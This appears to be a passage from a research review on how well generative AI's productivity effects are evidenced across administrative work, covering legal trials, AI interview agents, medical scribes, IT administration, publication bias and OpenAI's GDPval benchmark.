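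Lawyers, like compliance staff, read long documents, apply rules to facts and write up their reasoning, so trials of AI in legal work may offer some evidence about compliance work. The first randomized trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

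In late 2024, a follow-up study, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI searches legal sources and bases its answers on them. The working paper, released in March 2025, covered 127 students from two American universities. The published article covers 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent.

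There were six tasks, including an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. As Needham (2025) explains in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, in a random arrangement. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the working paper's results:

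| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 14 to 37% | 12 to 28% |
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8 to 15% | 10 to 28% |
| Invented items in all assignments | 3 | 11 |

The gains in quality were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. With o1-preview, students also produced deeper analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they only had to analyse one document that came with the assignment. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement.

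The trial's "productivity" figures are harder to interpret than its time savings, which are better to quote. The working paper reported productivity gains of up to 140%, while the abstract of the published article gives a range of 50 to 130%. These figures can't simply be output per hour, because Vincent's largest time saving, 37%, allows 59% more work per hour, and even combining that with its largest gain in quality gives only 83%.

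Invented material was rare with both tools. The 127 students each did two tasks with each tool, or about 254 assignments per tool. At most 1 in 23 assignments done with o1-preview contained an invention, and at most 1 in 85 done with Vincent. Vincent's rate was about the same as for students without AI. The comparison between the tools rests on only 14 inventions, 11 with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent. If both tools were equally prone to inventing material, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

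AI tools that search real sources can still produce errors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses an April 2026 case in which an American appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Westlaw. This one case shows that a practising lawyer can submit such errors, but not how often it happens.

#### Using AI early or late

A third trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, looked at when lawyers should use AI. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz posted it in April 2026. According to Midwest Frontier AI, it involved about 100 second- and third-year law students. They combined legal materials, applied the rules to a problem and revised their analysis.

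*Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, reports that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. It also covers the risks of using AI for revision. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) concludes that AI works best on well-defined tasks where lawyers can judge the output themselves, and that it may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning.

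### What might carry over to compliance

Faster drafting is the legal result most likely to carry over to compliance work. Once an analyst has gathered the evidence, a suspicious activity report or a report on a new customer resembles a legal memo. The students' savings of 12 to 37% are a more sensible starting point for this work than Co-Investigator AI's 61% or Elixirr's 88%, but they apply only to the writing. If an analyst spends a fifth of her week drafting and AI cuts that by a quarter, she saves 5% of her time.

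The gains in quality are less relevant to compliance. Clear prose helps the investigator who receives a report, but she most needs correct names, dates and amounts, and accuracy did not improve consistently in the legal trial. A well-written report can also make a weak suspicion look stronger. Gathering evidence may also be harder for AI in compliance, because the facts about one customer are often spread over several systems, while o1-preview's clearest gain in accuracy came from work with a single document.

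Security work is a closer comparison than law for the decision to close a money-laundering alert. Security analysts also sort a few real threats from many false alarms, and in Microsoft's phishing trial they missed far more of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared when they saw its verdict. Nobody seems to have run the same test on money-laundering alerts. A bank could do it cheaply by adding old, confirmed cases to the queue with a wrong recommendation to close them.

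Compliance work also lacks a safeguard that legal work has, which is review by an opponent. Opposing counsel has a strong reason to check a lawyer's citations, and a judge may check them too. An analyst who writes a suspicious activity report must avoid tipping off its subject, so the person best placed to spot an invented payment doesn't see the report.

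## Which kinds of work have been studied and which have not

Bono and colleagues call identity administration "an important administrative domain that has received little empirical attention", and suggest further studies of network security and compliance. They are right about identity administration, since the earlier trial by Bono and Xu was mostly about managing devices. Most other administrative work has also received little study, but job interviews and medical notes are large exceptions. Studies of both show that researchers can run good field experiments on administrative tasks.

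### Counting the studies

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) searched for studies that measured what people produce at work with generative AI, and left out those that only asked people how productive they felt. They found 45, and could convert the results of 41 into percentages. Coding was the most common subject, with 13 of the 41. The others included advertising, customer support, tutoring and short stories.

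More recent lists look similar. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, summarises 19 papers on particular tasks or jobs, up to March 2026. Seven are about programming, and none are about IT administration, compliance or accounting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list 14 laboratory trials on subjects as varied as legal drafting and chest X-rays, but none on those three fields either. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, written for the US Congress, summarises two studies, one on programmers and one on customer service agents.

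Programming accounts for about a third of the studies in the two broadest lists. All computer and mathematical occupations together make up 7.6% of US employment, according to Imas's summary of *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). That paper compared 43 tests of AI agents with the US labour market and found that the tests also concentrate on programming. Imas also reports that 88% of management work is digital, but that management makes up only 1.4% of what the tests cover.

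Workers other than programmers also use AI, so usage doesn't explain why some kinds of work have been studied more than others. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about which tasks they use it for. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow": people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

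Companies may cut administrative jobs before anyone has good evidence of how AI affects productivity in them. Imas cites a 2026 survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs, who expected routine clerical employment to fall by more than two percentage points over three years.

### What evidence exists for each kind of work

The table shows which types of study exist for the main kinds of administrative work, with programming and customer support for comparison. "Makers" means employees of the company that makes the tool wrote or co-wrote every study. A dash means no study turned up, although some may exist.

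| Work | Field experiment | Laboratory trial | Observational study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer support | Yes | — | Yes |
| Job interviews | Yes | — | — |
| Medical notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email, meetings and documents | Makers | Yes | Yes |
| IT administration | — | Makers | Makers |
| Security operations | — | Mostly makers | Mostly makers |
| Bookkeeping | — | Small pilot | Yes |
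| Compliance | — | Yes, mostly small | Makers |
| Benefits and tax casework | — | — | Self-reports only |
| Payroll | — | — | Claims without a comparison group |
| Procurement, insurance claims, records | — | — | — |

The last row is the least certain. Procurement, insurance claims and records management don't appear on Imas's list or among the laboratory trials in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, but neither Imas nor del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked specifically for studies of those jobs.

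In the laboratory trial of email and document work, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, Haslberger and colleagues (2025) asked 1,041 working-age people in Britain to edit an email, assess a policy and answer questions about a text. ChatGPT improved speed and quality on all three tasks. Quality improved least on the policy assessment, which was the most ambiguous task.

### Job interviews

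*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one of the largest field experiments on any kind of office work. A recruitment company was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines for 43 clients. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

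*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an experiment in which a company randomized 67,056 job applications. The main results compare the 53,660 applications where the applicant wasn't offered a choice of interviewer. Of the applicants interviewed by a human, 8.7% got an offer, compared with 9.7% of those interviewed by AI. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to start the job and still be there a month later. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

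These results are about who gets hired, and they don't show that recruiters got through more work. Among successful applicants who interviewed remotely, the AI group got an interview sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to review it and decide, compared with 2.6 days when they had done the interview themselves. The whole process took 22 days with AI and 19 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

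The financial savings are also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. A company would need about 8,500 interviews to recover an assumed set-up cost of $10,000 at the lowest AI price, and would never recover it at the highest. The calculation leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct.

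In Jabarian's study, the AI only asked the questions, and people judged the answers. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, misleadingly describes the study as a test of "machine screening".

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a second field experiment, on interviews in which applicants submit their answers online and the use of AI to assess them. Both experiments are about choosing new staff. Neither covers other human resources work, such as handling contracts, sick leave and complaints.

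### Doctors' notes

Doctors write up each consultation, and many now use an AI scribe, which listens to the conversation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct. Researchers have studied these tools much more than most administrative software. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews 27 sources on emergency medicine alone, including two randomized trials and ten cohort or other observational studies.

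The estimates of time saved vary enormously:

| Setting | Comparison | Less time on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated primary care visits | With and without a scribe | 69% |
| Emergency department, 10,336 visits | Visits with and without a scribe, adjusted | 28% |
| 12 dermatologists | Before and after | 22% |
| 3,442 physicians | Change among users and non-users | About 4% |

The 69% drop comes from *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, in which note-taking fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%. Visits did not become significantly shorter. In the emergency department, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a scribe saved doctors 73 seconds per patient, or 24 minutes in a shift if a doctor used it for all 20 patients. The study was observational, so doctors may have used the scribe for the patients it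 suited.

The last two rows come from *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*. Among the 3,442 physicians, time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes (9%) for those who used a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting over the same period. Subtracting the non-users' drop from the users' drop (difference-in-differences) leaves a saving of 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds per patient. This may be an underestimate if the users turned the scribe on for only some of their patients.

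Another study found a saving between these extremes. According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, doctors at several sites spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw about half a patient more per week. The same review describes a randomized trial in which two competing scribes both improved doctors' well-being, which is a benefit even if the time saving is small. The review also warns that scribes sometimes invent or omit details.

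### Why researchers study some jobs and not others

Researchers have studied how AI affects programming even though programming has no agreed unit of output. A review of studies of AI coding assistants by Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found that researchers use many different measures, and that results based on developers' perceptions are more often positive than those based on objective measures. The lack of an agreed unit is a common explanation for why administrative work has been studied so little, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. It also applies to only some administrative work. A policy official's work has no agreed unit of output, but a payroll office can count payslips and corrections.

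Confidential data is another obstacle, since researchers can't easily get access to tax files or a bank's suspicious activity reports. But medical records are at least as sensitive, and hospitals have still produced dozens of studies. Many hospitals employ researchers who already know how to get approval for a trial, whereas a procurement department usually has none.

Trials need many cases to detect rare but serious errors. Suppose a benefits office makes a serious mistake in 1 case out of 1,000, and AI doubles the rate. A trial would need roughly 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A laboratory trial with a few hundred freelancers couldn't cover that many cases, but a large organisation could. Imas describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast-cancer screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, 82 cancers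 appeared between screenings, compared with 93 in the ordinary group. Screening had presumably missed many of these cancers. That AI reads images and isn't generative, but the same trial design would work just as well for benefit claims.

Access to records is the most convincing explanation for why some kinds of work have been studied more than others. Anyone can download the history of a public project on GitHub. Call centres log every chat, and hospital software records how long a doctor spends on each note. IT administration also produces detailed logs, but they belong to thousands of separate customers, and the software vendor is often the only organisation that can analyse them together. Microsoft could compare hundreds of its customers, but a university researcher would have had to ask each one for permission.

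Small companies often lack the records needed to measure productivity. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) point to poor measurement and a lack of performance indicators, especially in small and medium-sized firms, in their International Labour Organization brief *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*. Such a firm may not be able to tell whether its bookkeeper got faster.

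### Do results from similar jobs carry over?

The gap would matter less if results from well-studied jobs also applied to the others. Bono and Xu suggest they do, at least partly. They argue that IT administration has a lot in common with software development, security analysis, consulting, legal analysis and customer support, so the similar effects they measured are "to some degree, expected". For example, an administrator working out why a sign-in failed searches, compares and summarises information much as a support agent does.

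This view has some support, since 83% of the 1,161 estimates that Coupé and Wu collected were positive. If a company gives an AI assistant to workers in an unstudied job that consists mostly of searching and drafting, the best guess is that they will get somewhat faster.

The size of the gain is much harder to predict. AI scribes cut the time doctors spent on notes by 69% in a simulated clinic, but by perhaps 4% in a large group of doctors in real clinics. Maier and colleagues found a similar drop between laboratories and companies in programming. Since the size of the effect varies this much within the same kind of work, we can't expect it to carry over from programming to procurement.

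Failures are even harder to predict from studies of another job. AI led consultants, central bank staff and security analysts into mistakes on particular tasks, and nobody could have predicted which ones from a study of press releases. Bono and Xu seem to accept this, since their introduction recommends studying each application individually.

### Who produces the evidence

Bono and colleagues' summary of other research on AI in enterprise IT cites four papers, all from Microsoft and all with Bono as an author. Microsoft disclosed its methods in unusual detail, and several of the problems described in earlier sections are visible only because it did. But there is no independent check on the findings, because the same company builds the tool, designs the test and writes up the result.

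Companies are also heavily involved in research on programming, but outsiders study the same tools and sometimes get very different results. METR, for example, found that experienced developers were slower with AI. By contrast, no outside group seems to have repeated either of Microsoft's trials with IT administrators.

A company can also choose not to publish a disappointing trial. Coupé and Wu looked for signs of missing results across the whole literature. In one test, they fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and used the line to predict what a study with no uncertainty would find. If small studies get published only when they find large effects, the line slopes upwards and this prediction is lower than the simple average. The estimated gain fell from 16.7% to 7.4%. A second version, which uses the square of the standard error, left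 it at 16.7%, and Coupé and Wu prefer that result. It is therefore unclear how much missing studies affect the estimate. A test like this would be useless for IT administrators, because there are only two trials of them.

The gains quoted in abstracts are also exaggerated. Twenty of the papers in Coupé and Wu's collection gave a percentage there, and these averaged about 33%, twice the pooled estimate.

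Independent researchers still depend on companies for access. The recruitment company supplied the data for Jabarian and Henkel's study but had no role in the analysis, and the two researchers registered the study in advance. Google Cloud provided some of the funding. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the recruitment company's chief AI economist and a five-year agreement for more data. He disclosed all of this, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but a researcher who wants more data has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that holds it.

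Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Task Expansion with Generative AI* may provide some independent evidence about IT work. It describes an experiment that tests whether AI lets apprentices do more advanced work and whether they understand less of it as a result. The tasks range from ordinary apprentice work to problems that an IT infrastructure architect might handle. Designing infrastructure is different from managing accounts and permissions, but it is closer to IT administration than most university research is.

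### Why GDPval can't fill the gap

OpenAI has tested AI models on a much wider range of jobs than researchers have covered in trials with workers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, medical secretaries and purchasing agents. They chose mostly digital occupations that account for a lot of wages in the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work.

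Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its output with a human professional's, without being told which is which. At the launch in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones in the paper, so that score is well out of date.

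GDPval measures what a model can produce alone, so a high score doesn't tell an employer how much time its staff would save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this with a formula. They assume that a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here w is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work. The tasks took an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, which gives 4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but using it would save only 11% of the professional's time. With the older GPT-4o, which had a w of 0.125, the task would take about 15% longer than by hand.

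By the same formula, if experts preferred the model's work every time, the task would still take about 114 minutes, a saving of 72%. Nearly all of the remaining time would be review, so any further saving would have to come from speeding that up, which GDPval doesn't test. The calculation may understate the saving, because a professional can often fix a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also assumes that reviewers always recognise a bad draft, and the security analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often didn't.

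The tasks leave out much of what makes administrative work difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. An identity administrator works in proprietary software on employees' accounts, and often has to ask a manager who should have access to what. The instructions for each task contain all the necessary context. When the researchers shortened the instructions and left out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what context it needed.

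Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most 2% of all its answers, but the time calculation counts them like any other draft that needs redoing. For a compliance officer, one such answer could do enough harm to outweigh all the time the model saved that year.
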